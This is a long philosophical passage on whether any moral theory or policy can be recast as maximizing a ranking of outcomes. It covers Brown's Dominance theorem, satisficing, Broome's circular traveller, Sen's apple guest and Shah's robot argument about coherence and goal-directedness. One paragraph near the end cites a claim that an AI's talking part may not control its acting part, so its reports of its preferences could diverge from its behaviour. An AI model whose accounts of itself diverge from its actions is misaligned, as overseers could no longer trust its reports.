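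The most general form of the recipe works without identifying what matters under a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Footian Procedure, which ranks the outcome of each permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative. For a theory that divides acts only into right and wrong, scores of 1 and 0 would be enough. A commenter in the 2012 thread made much the same point about agents in general, calling it "as true as it is irrelevant" that any agent maximizes a function that assigns 1 to doing what it wants to do and 0 to doing what it doesn't.

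The procedure can still fail if no ranking fits a theory's verdicts. Brown's examples include dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. Even if the procedure always worked, that wouldn't show that the theories belong under Louise's consequentialist umbrella. Baumann quotes Brown's analogy of a man who hires someone to paint his red house blue. The painter instead builds a blue copy next door and leaves the original red. Similarly, building a consequentialist copy of Ana's theory doesn't make her a consequentialist.

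Peterson draws a stronger conclusion from the recipe. He argues that consequentialists can account for rights, duties and virtues, while theories based on them can't account for the fundamental importance of consequences. He therefore thinks it would be "virtually impossible not to be a consequentialist". The opening post of the LessWrong thread quoted this argument with approval.

He also wants more than an order, because expected utilities depend on the gaps between the numbers. He gets the gaps from moral doubt, using a theorem of Luce's from 1959. Luce assumed that choosing in stages, first between red and white wine and then between bottles, gives each bottle the same probability as choosing from the whole list at once. Peterson replaces the probability of choosing a bottle with the probability that an act has the highest moral status on the menu. Each act then has a utility u such that

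probability that act f has the highest status = u(f) / (sum of u over all acts on the menu).

If Ana is 99% sure that honesty has the higher status and gives lying the remaining 1%, honesty gets 99 times the utility of lying. The ratio is finite even though her theory forbids lying absolutely, and Peterson counts this as an advantage because nobody is completely sure about a real act. But the ratio measures how sure Ana is that the lie is wrong, not how wrong it is. If she were equally sure that a murder was wrong, the murder would get the same ratio as a lie about the food. As her doubt approaches zero, the utilities, scaled to add up to 1, approach 1 for honesty and 0 for lying, the same values as in the commenter's function.

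### Rewriting consequentialism as a set of duties

The asymmetry argument also requires the opposite translation to fail, and Peterson argues for this only in a short footnote. He writes that many versions of consequentialism let a large enough good outweigh any bad consequence, so murdering a friend could be right if it saved many others. Standard theories of rights, duty and virtue imply that murdering a friend is always wrong. He concludes that consequentialism can't be a version of any of them.

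This compares unusual forms of consequentialism with the usual forms of its rivals. The usual form of consequentialism ranks outcomes the same way for everyone and can't reproduce Ana's ban either. If Peterson can change the ranking to fit the theory, his opponents can change the duties in the same way. A commenter in the thread gave the example of the rule "Always and everywhere choose the action which maximizes utility." A person who follows it has one duty, with no exceptions, and always reaches the same verdict as a utilitarian.

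Philosophers call this reverse translation *deontologizing*. Sachs's method, which works for any set of verdicts, is to write a list of dos and don'ts, one for each verdict. If it would be wrong to kill Jones, the list includes "DON'T kill Jones". The list resembles the lookup table that an arbitrary policy needs and has a similar weakness. Baumann doubts that such a list deserves to be called a moral theory, and notes that Shelly Kagan compared a similar idea to a shopping list.

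Baumann suggests making the list shorter and more general with what W. D. Ross called *prima facie duties*, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. Ana could have a general duty not to lie, and a duty to help that outweighs it in exactly the cases where a utilitarian would lie. Someone has to choose those weights to fit the utilitarian's verdicts, so this is Dreier's fine-tuning in reverse. Hurley's *Consequentializing and Deontologizing* instead evaluates acts as better or worse without deriving their value from the states of affairs they bring about.

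Portmore suggests that a Kantian could declare that we treat humanity as an end in itself if and only if we give everyone's interests equal consideration in maximizing total utility. Her theory would then give the same verdicts as utilitarianism while keeping a Kantian principle. Baumann points out that this works only if the principle is vague enough to reinterpret. If acts are right under a theory because they benefit God's chosen people, and the theory defines who these people are, no reinterpretation will make it agree with a utilitarian who would sometimes sacrifice them for others.

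Even with that limit, deontologizing removes most of the asymmetry. If a theory's defenders counted as consequentialists because a consequentialist theory can match its verdicts, then utilitarians would count as Kantians because a Kantian theory can match theirs. Portmore thinks it absurd to hold all these rival views at once, and so rejects the inference from matching verdicts to a single theory. Sachs calls the recipe a double-edged sword because it gives consequentialists the common-sense verdicts but also lets their opponents borrow the same ranking and agree that it's always permissible to bring about the outcome one has most reason to prefer. The opponents still can't accept that the outcome makes the act right, so the two sides now disagree about what explains an act's rightness.

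### Gimmicks and motives

Brown argues that if consequentialism can match every theory, it becomes empty. This objection applies to consequentialism as a family of theories, but not to each theory in it. The claim that some ranking of outcomes gives the right verdicts rules nothing out, but Ana's agent- and time-relative ranking forbids a great deal. Peterson accepts that the general thesis has no practical implications, but values it for the tools it brings to ethics, such as a distinction between duties a person actually fulfils and duties she can expect to fulfil.

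In 1988 Peter Vallentyne complained about "gimmicky" representations of moral theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Nozick's 1974 book for a similar charge. Baumann notes that Dreier credited Vallentyne's 1988 paper as a forerunner of his recipe. Vallentyne had already argued in *The teleological/deontological distinction* (1987) that the important question is whether a theory makes rightness depend only on goodness. The declining penalties for lies show why this matters. They formally make the rightness of honesty depend on the value of outcomes, but we chose those values by looking at which acts were right.

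How damaging this is depends on why someone consequentializes. Dreier and Louise do it to show that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant, so a gimmick is enough for their purpose. Seth Lazar does it to apply decision theory to duties when people don't know all the facts, and he doesn't claim that the ranking explains why acts are right. But verdicts about cases without uncertainty may fix only the order of outcomes, so the moral theory also has to determine how much better one outcome is than another, for example by implying that some wrongs are much worse than others.

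Portmore wants a consequentialist theory that people could believe. He is motivated by an idea that Philippa Foot described but argued against, that it must be a mistake to prefer a worse outcome to a better one. Many people who reject utilitarianism still find something like this compelling. If they could rank outcomes differently, they could keep the idea without concluding that Ana should lie whenever a lie would make people better off overall.

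Portmore answers the charge of gimmickry by giving up perfect matching. He keeps the link between better acts and better outcomes, and revises his judgements about both until they fit together, even if this means abandoning some of the original theory's verdicts. A ranking then needs support from what people have reason to prefer, independent of the verdict it's meant to deliver. The claim that Ana should care more about her own lies than about Ben's has some such support, since most people feel differently about what they have done themselves. This support is stronger for killing than for false compliments about dinner. The declining penalties have no such support, so his method would presumably rule them out.

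In the 1993 paper that introduced the recipe, Dreier argued for a different distinction, between agent-neutral theories, which give everyone the same aims, and agent-centred ones. If only theories with a single ranking for everyone count as consequentialist, the agent-relative version of Ana's ban doesn't qualify. One LessWrong commenter found it hardly surprising that almost everything counts as consequentialist without this restriction. Another replied that agent-neutral consequentialism is just one popular form.

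## A theory that accepts good enough

Many people doubt that morality always requires the best available act. On *satisficing* theories, an act is right if its outcome is good enough. Brown uses satisficing utilitarianism to show that consequentializing has limits. Under this theory, an act is right if and only if it yields at least 0.8 times the total well-being of every alternative. Two menus are enough to show that no ranking of outcomes gives the theory's verdicts, even though only well-being matters in it and it therefore seems much closer to consequentialism than Ana's ban on lying.

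| Well-being of the worlds on the menu | Least that counts as good enough | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 120 | 96 | 100, 120 | 80 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 | 60 |

On the menu with 120, the world worth 100 is right and the world worth 80 is wrong, so a ranking has to put 100 above 80. But 100 is available on the other menu too, so the ranking would make 80 wrong there, even though it is right under the theory.

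A stricter standard doesn't help. Suppose an act is right only if it yields at least 0.99 times the well-being of every alternative. An act that yields 99 is then right when the only alternative yields 100. Adding an alternative that yields 101 raises the minimum to 99.99, which makes the first act wrong and leaves the second right. The same happens with any fraction between 0 and 1.

The problem comes from tying the standard to the best alternative. Suppose instead that an act is right if it yields at least 50 units of well-being, or the most available when nothing reaches 50. This theory also accepts good enough, but we can easily consequentialize it by ranking worlds by well-being and counting any amount above 50 as 50. All the worlds that reach 50 then tie for first, and if none does, the one with the most well-being ranks first.

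### Brown's three conditions

Brown gives a general test for whether a ranking can capture a moral theory. In his model, an agent faces a finite menu of possible worlds, one for each act she could perform, and a moral theory determines which of them are right for her to choose. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that, for every agent and every menu, the right worlds are those at least as good as everything else on the menu. A ranking is complete if every two worlds are comparable.

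Brown proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it meets three conditions.

- *Agent Neutrality*: if two agents face the same menu, the same worlds are right for both.
- *No Moral Dilemmas*: every menu contains at least one right world.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong on one menu, y is not right on any other menu that contains both.

Satisficing utilitarianism meets Agent Neutrality, because it never matters who is choosing, and No Moral Dilemmas, because the best world on a menu is always good enough. It fails Dominance when x is 100 and y is 80. Ana's ban fails Agent Neutrality. If she and Ben could each choose between a world where only she lies and one where only he lies, each would have to choose the world where the other person lies.

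### Building the ranking from pairs

A theory with such a ranking meets the conditions. The ranking is the same for everyone, and a finite menu always has something at the top. If x is right and y is wrong on some menu, x must rank above y, so y can't be at the top of any menu that includes x.

The other half of the proof constructs a ranking from verdicts that meet the conditions. Brown counts world y as at least as good as world x if y is right on a menu containing only x and y. By No Moral Dilemmas, at least one of the two is right, so the ranking is complete.

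The ranking also has to be transitive. Suppose it isn't, so that z is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as x, but z is not at least as good as x. Then x is right and z is wrong when the choice is between x and z. Now consider the menu {x, y, z}.

1. z is not right, because of Dominance and the verdict on {x, z}.
2. y is not right. If it were, y would be right and z wrong, and Dominance would make z wrong on {y, z}. But z is right there, because it is at least as good as y.
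3. x is not right either. If it were, x would be right and y wrong, and Dominance would make y wrong on {x, y}, where it is right.

Nothing on the menu is right, which contradicts No Moral Dilemmas.

This ranking gives the correct verdicts on larger menus too. If x is right on a large menu, it must also be right when paired with any other world y from that menu. Otherwise y would be right and x wrong in the pair, and Dominance would make x wrong on the large menu. If x is wrong on the large menu, some other world y is right on that menu, and Dominance makes x wrong when the two are paired, so x ranks below y. Agent Neutrality extends the ranking from one agent to all of them. No other ranking gives the correct verdicts on every menu, because two rankings that disagree about a pair of worlds give different verdicts when those are the only options.

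The construction fails at transitivity for satisficing utilitarianism. When the choice is between worlds worth 80 and 100, both are right, so they tie. 100 and 120 tie for the same reason. Transitivity would then require 80 to tie with 120, but 80 is wrong when the alternative is 120, so 120 ranks strictly higher. Similarly, someone might not taste the difference between neighbouring cups of coffee, each slightly sweeter than the last, but easily tell the first cup from the tenth.

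### Dilemmas and self-sacrifice

Brown's example of a theory with moral dilemmas absolutely forbids violating rights but recognizes so many rights that people sometimes can't avoid violating one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentializing describes two replies. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas aren't plausible, so they don't refute the claim about plausible theories. Peterson instead ranks the outcomes in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Every outcome then ranks below another, so every act is wrong.

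Peterson's reply gives up transitivity, and it also needs at least three options. Suppose Ana has made two promises and can keep only one, and breaking either is wrong. Each outcome would then have to rank above the other. A dilemma could even have only one option. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, mention a theory on which murder is wrong even if it is the only thing the agent can do. To reproduce that verdict, we would have to say that the murder's outcome is not as good as itself.

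Dreier's reply seems better here, but he can't use it every time. As *Going Algorithmic* points out, consequentializers won't want to call too many theories implausible, because that would make their claim uninteresting. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible, but he concludes that consequentialism says something substantial by ruling them out, and he thinks it is correct.

He also uses Ted Sider's self-other utilitarianism to show a failure of Dominance. This theory lets people sacrifice their own well-being even when doing so makes the total smaller. An act is right if it yields the most total well-being, either for everyone or for everyone except the agent.

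| World | Agent's well-being | Other person's well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do well | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the other does well | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the agent does well | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When all three worlds are available, the agent may choose the first, because it has the highest total, or the second, where she makes the sacrifice, because no world is better for the other person. She may not choose the third, where only she does well. If we remove the first world, the remaining two have equal totals and both are right. The third world has therefore gone from wrong to right, even though she could still make the sacrifice.

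### Rankings that depend on who is choosing or what else is available

The main reply to Brown's argument is that a ranking may vary. Agent-relative rankings already handle Ana's ban. For satisficing utilitarianism, we could make rankings relative to the menu of available options, so that 100 is better than 80 when the third option is 120, but equal to 80 when the third option is 60.

Brown considers how to describe this as maximizing one thing. Two runners in a race both want to win, so in a way they share a goal, although different finishes would satisfy them. Similarly, Ana and Ben might both aim at what is best relative to the person choosing. We can represent this with a single ranking of pairs, each made up of a world and a person. Ana then chooses by comparing the pairs that contain her, and Ben by comparing the pairs that contain him.

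He objects that such a ranking is never unique. It has to place, for example, the world where Ben lies, considered from Ana's position, above or below the world where Ana lies, considered from Ben's. No verdict depends on this placement, because nobody ever chooses between pairs with different people in them. We could move all of Ben's pairs above or below all of Ana's, and everyone would still have to do the same things. So if any ranking of pairs fits the theory, many do, but Brown's definition requires exactly one. He makes the same objection to ranking pairs of worlds and menus.

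He insists on exactly one because, in his definition, "the good" names whatever people act rightly by maximizing. He compares it to "phlogiston", eighteenth-century chemists' name for the substance they thought burning things release. "The substance released in burning is released in burning" is false, though it sounds trivially true, because there is no such substance. "The thing that ought to be maximized ought to be maximized" can likewise be false, if no such thing exists or if more than one does.

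Maximizing the good has to be sufficient for acting rightly as well as necessary. Otherwise, Brown notes, the number of integers would qualify as the good, since no act makes that number smaller and so every act maximizes it. Likewise, every policy maximizes a constant utility function.

A defender of agent-relative rankings could avoid the problematic comparisons by giving each person a separate ranking of worlds, instead of combining them into one ranking of pairs. If a person's verdicts meet No Moral Dilemmas and Dominance, her verdicts on two-world menus determine her whole ranking, so there is exactly one way to assign rankings to people. Brown would presumably answer that each person now has a different good, so there is no single thing that everyone ought to maximize. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether "the good" has to be the same for everyone. Ana's ranking still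 has to give the right verdict on every menu she might face.

Menu-relative rankings have a much worse problem. Dietrich and List include in each option's description the context in which someone chooses it, so every option occurs in only one context. We can then rank the permitted options in each context above the forbidden ones without contradiction. This works for satisficing utilitarianism and for any other set of verdicts. Dietrich and List call the resulting ranking "completely uninformative", since it only restates the verdicts.

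A ranking can conflict with a theory's verdicts only if the same outcomes appear on more than one menu. Such conflicts remain possible for each agent when rankings are agent-relative, but not when they are fully menu-relative.

### What if some worlds are incomparable?

Brown chose his definition because he thought it would make consequentializing easy. For example, it requires only that the verdicts match, not that acts are right *because* their outcomes are best. But it is quite strict about the ranking, which affects the examples.

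If we allow some pairs of worlds to be incomparable, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good, we have to decide what counts as best. Brown imagines promising to show a friend one of the most impressive sights in Britain and taking him to Salisbury Cathedral. The friend could complain if Stonehenge were more impressive, but not if the two are merely incomparable, because then nothing is more impressive than what he saw. By the same reasoning, an act should be right if no alternative has a better outcome.

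On this version, satisficing utilitarianism has a ranking after all. One world is better than another if the second has less than 80% of the first's well-being, and otherwise neither is better. So 120 is better than 80, but 100 isn't better than 80, and 120 isn't better than 100. When the options are 100, 80 and 120, only 80 has a better alternative. When 60 replaces 120, only 60 has a better alternative. This matches the theory's verdicts exactly, and the ranking doesn't depend on the agent or the menu.

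Brown rejects this ranking because it isn't unique. Take two worlds that each contain 100 units of well-being and differ only in the number of pigeons. Satisficing utilitarianism treats them alike on every menu, so we could count them as equal or as incomparable without changing a verdict. If we allow incomplete rankings but require each theory to have exactly one, no two different worlds can be equally good. He takes this as a reason not to define consequentialism this way.

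It seems at least as good a reason to drop the demand for exactly one ranking. Whether the pigeon worlds are equal or incomparable makes no difference to what anyone should do. Consequentialism still has content if it requires only that at least one incomplete ranking fits. For example, if an act is right, it must stay right when we remove some of the other options, because removing options can't add a better one. Amartya Sen's guest, who takes an apple from a full bowl but politely leaves the last one, breaks this rule.

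The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentializing uses a definition of this weaker kind, on which an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranking outcome. It therefore classifies self-other utilitarianism as a form of consequentialism. On that theory, one outcome ranks above another only if it is better both in total and for everyone except the agent. This differs slightly from Brown's wording of Sider's theory but gives the same verdicts on the menus above. Brown, however, uses the theory as an example of what consequentialism can't match.

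*An Investigation into the Formal Representation of Normative Moral Theories* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Bristol, finds the same pattern more widely. Some versions of consequentialism don't fit its formal model of a representative version, and the features that prevent them from fitting also appear in theories that philosophers have thought impossible to consequentialize. Brown's theorem is correct whichever definition we prefer, but his claim that satisficing theories resist consequentializing depends on requiring either a complete ranking or a unique one.

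He suggests that a satisficer can use the result to avoid the awkward claim that we sometimes needn't do what is best. She could say instead that "the good", as he defines it, doesn't exist.

### A robot can't violate Dominance

Brown's conditions also apply to policies if we replace worlds with complete histories and count whatever the policy goes on to produce as right. For the robot that twitches twice, left or right each time, in a world without chance, the menu at any point is the set of complete histories that are still possible. At the start, the menu contains all four histories. After a left twitch it contains left-left and left-right, and after a right twitch it contains right-left and right-right.

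Any two of these menus are either nested or completely separate, however long the robot runs. If one point comes later on a path through the other, its menu is contained in the earlier one, since everything still possible at the later point was possible before. Otherwise, the paths have already separated, and the menus have nothing in common.

Agent Neutrality makes no difference here because there is only one agent. No Moral Dilemmas holds because a policy specifies an action after every history, so at each point the robot would go on to produce exactly one complete history.

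Dominance could fail only if two complete histories x and y were both on two menus and the robot produced x from one and y from the other. Menus that share histories are nested, so one menu's starting point lies on the way to the other's. Both x and y pass through the later point. Whether the robot produces x or y from the earlier point, it reaches the later point along the way and produces the same history from there, so Dominance can't fail.

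This holds for every fixed policy, including one chosen by tossing coins. Brown's theorem does not show that every such policy maximizes a ranking, because it assumes that every finite set of worlds is a menu for every agent. Brown's proof uses menus with two and three worlds. The robot's four complete histories form 15 possible menus, but the robot faces only three of them. For example, it never has to choose between just left-left and right-right.

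Without this assumption, a theory can meet all three conditions and still fit no consistent ranking. Suppose the only menus are {x, y}, {y, z} and {z, x}, and the right choices according to a theory are x, y and z respectively. No two menus share more than one world, so Dominance rules nothing out, and the theory also meets the other two conditions. But a ranking that fits the theory would have to put x above y, y above z, and z above x, which no consistent ranking can do.

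Nested and separate menus can't produce such a circle, since the utility function with weights of 1/2 and 1/4 gives a ranking for every policy. Suppose the robot's policy is to twitch left and then right, and to twitch right again if something forces its first twitch to the right. The function gives left-right 3/4, left-left 1/2, right-right 1/4 and right-left 0. The history the robot would produce has the highest number on each of the three menus.

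Other rankings work too. We could put right-right above left-left, or put left-left at the bottom. Any order works if left-right comes first and right-right is above right-left. Without ties, three orders work for this policy and three for each of the other seven, which accounts for all 24 ways of ordering four histories. So by Brown's strict definition, none of the eight policies would count as maximizing the good, although each maximizes some ranking.

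This also weakens his objection to agent-relative rankings. The ranking here is not unique even with one agent and ordinary rankings of histories, because some pairs never come up for comparison. If we limited utilitarians to choices that people could actually face, their ranking might not be unique either.

### When people never face the same worlds

Brown admits that his assumption about menus is unrealistic. You can't choose a world in which you never existed, because you already exist when you choose. If we consider only realistic choices, there might be no world that both Ana and Ben could choose. Agent Neutrality would then rule nothing out, he says, because there would never be two agents' verdicts on the same menu to compare. He leaves this open as another way of consequentializing.

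If Ana's worlds and Ben's worlds were separate, a single ranking for everyone could capture the ban on lying. We would order Ana's worlds by how many lies she tells and Ben's by how many he tells, then put all of hers above all of his, or the other way round. The ranking would be the same whoever was choosing, and neither of them would have to lie to prevent the other's lies. Oddie and Milne worked on agent-neutral representations of moral theories in *Act and value* (1991), twenty years before Brown's theorem.

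A ranking like this is agent-neutral only in a weak sense, because which lies it counts still depends on who is choosing. Dietrich and List distinguish two meanings of the term. In the first, a theory is agent-neutral if the same properties matter whoever is choosing. Almost any theory has an agent-neutral version in this sense, because a property can mention the agent. For example, "the agent tells no lies" is the same property whether Ana or Ben is choosing. In the second, the properties that matter may not mention the agent at all, so some theories have no agent-neutral version.

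People's worlds are also probably less separate than this requires. If Ana drinks tea while Ben drinks coffee, both acts result in the same world. Agent Neutrality would still impose no constraint unless they shared an entire menu. But with three or more people, the menus could produce the circle of x, y and z even if no two menus shared more than one world, and then no single ranking would work.

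### Giving the robot the same choice twice

The two menus that caused trouble for satisficing utilitarianism, {100, 80, 120} and {100, 80, 60}, share two worlds, but neither contains the other. This never happens with a robot's menus of complete histories. If two of them share a history, one menu contains the other.

An engineer might try to create such an overlap. Suppose the robot normally twitches left twice, and she jams its motor so that right-right is no longer possible. This shouldn't change its behavior, since it wasn't going to twitch right twice anyway, but the robot now goes right-left. It appears to prefer left-left to right-left when right-right is possible, and right-left to left-left when it isn't, which looks like a violation of Dominance.

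But the robot can react to the jam only if it detects it, perhaps through a warning light. Its history then begins with the light on instead of off, so left-left during a jam is a different complete history from left-left in normal conditions. The two menus therefore have nothing in common, and the weighted function fits the robot again. Dietrich and List had to add the context to each option by hand, but a history already includes whatever the robot can observe about its context. To call the robot inconsistent, the engineer has to say that the light makes no difference to the outcome, which restricts the utility functions she will accept.

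When a commenter objected that "all behaviour maximizes expected utility" is misleading, Rohin Shah agreed that the claim isn't vacuous if we know a system's counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in situations that don't arise. This is right for some kinds of outcome, but it concedes too much if outcomes are complete histories, because the weighted function already fits what the robot would do after histories it never reaches by itself. Counterfactual choices are informative only when their outcomes also appear on other menus and the system could choose differently there.

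The turning robot meets that requirement if its outcomes are final directions, because north and south are both available at the start and after either first turn. Half of its eight policies choose south at one point and north at another, so no ranking that puts one direction above the other fits them.

The commenter similarly argued that the theorems have real consequences for a bacterium looking for food, because food is scarce and we can say in advance what counts as using it well. Shah agreed that the extra assumptions are often easy and obvious in cases like this. But he still objected to arguing from intelligence alone, because someone who knows only that a system is intelligent doesn't know what it would choose from other menus or which outcomes it would treat as the same.

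## A traveller with circular preferences, and a guest who leaves the last apple

We could defend the jammed robot against a charge of inconsistency by counting its warning light as part of the outcome, and people can defend their own choices in the same way. The philosopher John Broome examined the limits of this defence in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using a traveller called Maurice. When he has only two options, Maurice chooses visiting Rome over mountaineering, staying at home over visiting Rome, and mountaineering over staying at home.

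He therefore prefers Rome to mountaineering, home to Rome, and mountaineering to home. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's transitivity condition, so no utility function on the three holidays fits his choices.

Maurice has reasons for these preferences. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather visit Rome. Sightseeing bores him, so he would rather stay at home than visit Rome. But he thinks it is cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. He doesn't think it is cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because he considers visiting Rome cultured.

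### Two ways of staying at home

If cowardice matters to Maurice, staying at home after refusing the mountains isn't the same to him as staying at home after refusing Rome. Once we count these as two outcomes, his preferences form an ordinary ranking:

1. home after refusing Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home after refusing the mountains

We can even use the ranking to predict what Maurice would do if a friend offered him all three holidays at once. Staying at home would then mean refusing the mountains, which is at the bottom of his ranking, so he should go to Rome. If we had distinguished only three outcomes, we couldn't have predicted his choice, because for each holiday there is another he prefers.

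But the transitivity condition doesn't limit how finely we distinguish outcomes. We could also distinguish Rome when the alternative was home from Rome when the alternative was the mountains, and do the same for every other holiday and menu. Each outcome would then appear on only one menu, as it does when Dietrich and List add the context to every option, so no pattern of choices could violate transitivity.

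We can count patterns of choice to see how much content each way of dividing the outcomes leaves. If Maurice is never indifferent, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns across three menus of two holidays each and one menu of all three.

| What counts as an outcome | Patterns that fit some ranking | Patterns ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| The three holidays | 6 | 18 |
| The three holidays, with home divided by whether he refused the mountains | 10 | 14 |
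| Each holiday on each menu | 24 | 0 |

The 10 in the middle row is 2 × 5. Either choice between home and Rome fits a ranking, because home after refusing Rome appears on no other menu. The other three menus allow 12 patterns of choice, of which 5 fit a ranking. All eight patterns of choice between pairs are now consistent, so transitivity rules out a pattern only once Maurice faces all three holidays together.

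Rohin Shah describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a way to describe choices compactly, and unlimited splitting also removes this advantage. Ten holidays form 45 pairs. If a traveller's choices are transitive, we can work out all 45 from a list of the ten holidays in order of preference. If we count each holiday as a different outcome depending on what the alternative was, the list has 90 entries, two for each pair, and we can't write it until we know what the traveller would choose from each pair.

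### Preferences that no choice could reveal

James Dreier, whose recipe turned Ana's ban on lying into a ranking, took up this problem three years later in *Rational preference* (1996). He notes that "utility" and "preference" have no single agreed meaning in decision theory. Someone predicting what corporations will do might take utility to be profit, which would make decision theory an empirical theory. Dreier asks what utility could mean if decision theory is instead about how it is rational to act.

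Dreier thinks it is misleading to read decision theory as advice to maximize expected utility, because a person who violates the axioms has no utility function to maximize, and one who obeys them is already maximizing hers. He prefers the advice "Attend to the Axioms!", which is useful only if someone could fail to follow it. He saw that *fine individuation*, which means distinguishing outcomes by details such as what else was available, threatens to make the axioms trivial, so that no one could violate them.

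Maurice ranks staying home after refusing Rome above staying home after refusing the mountains, but no one could offer him a choice between the two, because which one he gets depends on whether he was offered Rome or the mountains. Dreier calls such a preference *impractical* and points out that no possible behaviour could reveal it. Transitivity still requires Maurice's impractical preferences to be consistent with his others, but we can't tell from his behaviour whether they are.

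Dreier adds that Maurice's choices couldn't show that his preferences are circular even if we described his options without mentioning the alternatives he turned down. Suppose he picks Rome over the mountains in May, home over Rome in June, and the mountains over home in July. The trip to Rome he accepted in May is different from the one he refused in June, since they take place at different times and may differ in other ways that matter to him. Any series of choices contains differences like these.

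Dreier's solution, as Shah summarizes it, is to ask Maurice whether staying at home is the same to him whatever he refused. If he says it is, we can conclude that his preferences are inconsistent. This seems reasonable for a person who knows his own preferences and answers honestly, but it relies on more than his choices.

Asking is less promising for an AI system. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Yudkowsky (2026) writes that using two leading models gave him the impression that the part of the AI that talks to people wasn't in charge of the part that writes code or prose. If he is right, a model could sincerely say that it treats two outcomes alike while the part that acts treats them differently. His evidence is personal observation, so it is only a reason to be cautious about asking.

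Shah read Dreier's paper only after publishing *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the post with the twitching robot, and then said the paper contained basically all of the post's technical content. Dreier had therefore published both the method for consequentializing and the main objection to inferring goals from utility functions by 1996, twenty-two years before Shah's post. Shah seems to have reached the objection independently.

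### Broome's restriction

Broome's own solution is to count two outcomes as different only if the difference between them justifies preferring one to the other. If refusing the mountains makes an evening at home worse, because cowardice is bad, then Maurice is right to distinguish the two evenings and his preferences are consistent. If declining a holiday isn't cowardly, or if this sort of cowardice doesn't matter, then the two evenings are the same outcome and his preferences are circular, even if he thinks the difference matters.

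Suppose a second traveller enjoys staying at home only after turning down a place whose name begins with R, and so makes the same choices as Maurice. He distinguishes the same outcomes as Maurice, so the same four-place ranking fits him. Broome would still say that he is irrational, because the first letter of a place he isn't visiting can't justify a preference about staying at home.

Many people will object that Broome's restriction asks too much of a theory of rationality. According to Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, the theory is usually interpreted as treating reason as an instrument for achieving a person's ends, whatever they are. Those ends might include helping other people or setting up just institutions. On this interpretation, the second traveller's taste is odd but not irrational. Broome's restriction makes rationality depend on *substantive* norms,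 meaning norms about what is worth preferring, when the axioms were supposed to require only consistency.

Broome accepts this consequence and uses it against followers of David Hume. Many of them hold that preferences can be irrational when they don't fit together, but that no preference is irrational by itself. Broome replies that this position is unstable, because if travellers may draw any distinctions they like, requiring their preferences to fit together doesn't rule anything out.

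I don't think his opponents have to give in so quickly. They could say that the relevant distinctions are the ones a traveller actually cares about, whether or not he should. Maurice cares about cowardice and the second traveller cares about the letter R, so both are consistent. A third traveller who made the same choices but didn't care about any difference between one evening at home and another would be inconsistent. On this view, the axioms still rule out some preferences without a norm about what is worth wanting. But the view needs a fact about what the traveller cares about that his choices don't settle, and Dreier needs the same kind of fact when he proposes to ask.

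A review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality* considers another option, which is to treat utility as a measure of how good outcomes are rather than of preference. Maurice's opinion would then have no bearing on whether the two evenings at home differ in utility. Bermúdez objects that such a theory can't guide action, because people can't use the relation "better than" directly in practical reasoning. This objection is more serious for someone planning a holiday than for someone consequentializing a moral theory, whose ranking is already meant to order outcomes by goodness.

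### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest raises the same issue, but here the extra distinction is much easier to accept. The guest, who likes apples, takes the red one when a red and a green apple are left in the bowl. He takes nothing when only the red one is left, because he thinks it's rude to take the last apple.

Suppose the guest's rules of politeness are a small moral theory and the outcomes are "he has the red apple", "he has the green apple" and "he has nothing". When the bowl holds only the red apple, having nothing is right and having the red apple is wrong. When it holds both apples, having the red apple is right, even though he could still have nothing. This breaks Brown's Dominance condition.

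We could instead describe the options as "he takes the last apple" and "he takes one apple and leaves another". These never occur on the same menu or swap places between menus, so the guest no longer breaks Dominance. His behaviour is the same under both descriptions, so whether he is a counterexample to consequentialism depends on which one we use.

Broome's restriction favours the second description. Taking the last apple leaves nothing for the other guests, which seems a good reason to prefer the outcome where one remains. We can also see the difference in the bowl. Maurice's two evenings at home, by contrast, might be exactly alike once he shuts his front door, so they would differ only in what he refused.

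Knowing what is left in the bowl isn't always enough, though. Suppose two apples are left, the guest takes the red one, and then someone else takes the green one. The guest has an apple and the bowl is empty, just as if he had taken the last one, but he hasn't been rude. To distinguish these cases, we need to know what happened as well as where the apples ended up.

The satisficing utilitarian can't defend herself in the same way. She would have to say that a world with 80 units of well-being is a different outcome when 120 was available than when the best alternative was 100. On her theory only well-being matters, and both worlds contain 80 units of it, so the difference in alternatives can't justify a preference between them. She could add that it is stingy to pass up so much well-being, much as Maurice thinks it cowardly to pass up the mountains, but then something besides well-being would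 matter on her theory. Under Broome's restriction, the guest's defence therefore works but the satisficer still violates Dominance, whereas unlimited splitting would excuse them both.

### Apples, bananas and cherries

In discussions of AI, circular preferences usually come up as a way of losing money. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the exchange. A trader swaps the agent's apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, taking a cent each time. The agent then has its apple back but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

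Philosophers call this a *money pump*, and it is supposed to show that a sensible agent will avoid circular preferences. But the loss is obvious only if we look only at what the agent has at the end. If outcomes are complete histories, the agent may have wanted to hold a cherry for a while, then a banana, then an apple again.

Suppose the agent gets three cents' worth of satisfaction each from holding a cherry after the first step, a banana after the second and an apple after the third, and nothing from any other fruit at those times. One round of trades costs three cents and gives it nine cents' worth of satisfaction, a gain of six. Keeping the apple throughout gives it only three cents' worth, at the third step, so it does better by trading. A commenter under Shah's post gave a general function of this type, in which the agent's favourite item changes at each step and the cycle repeats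 every three steps.

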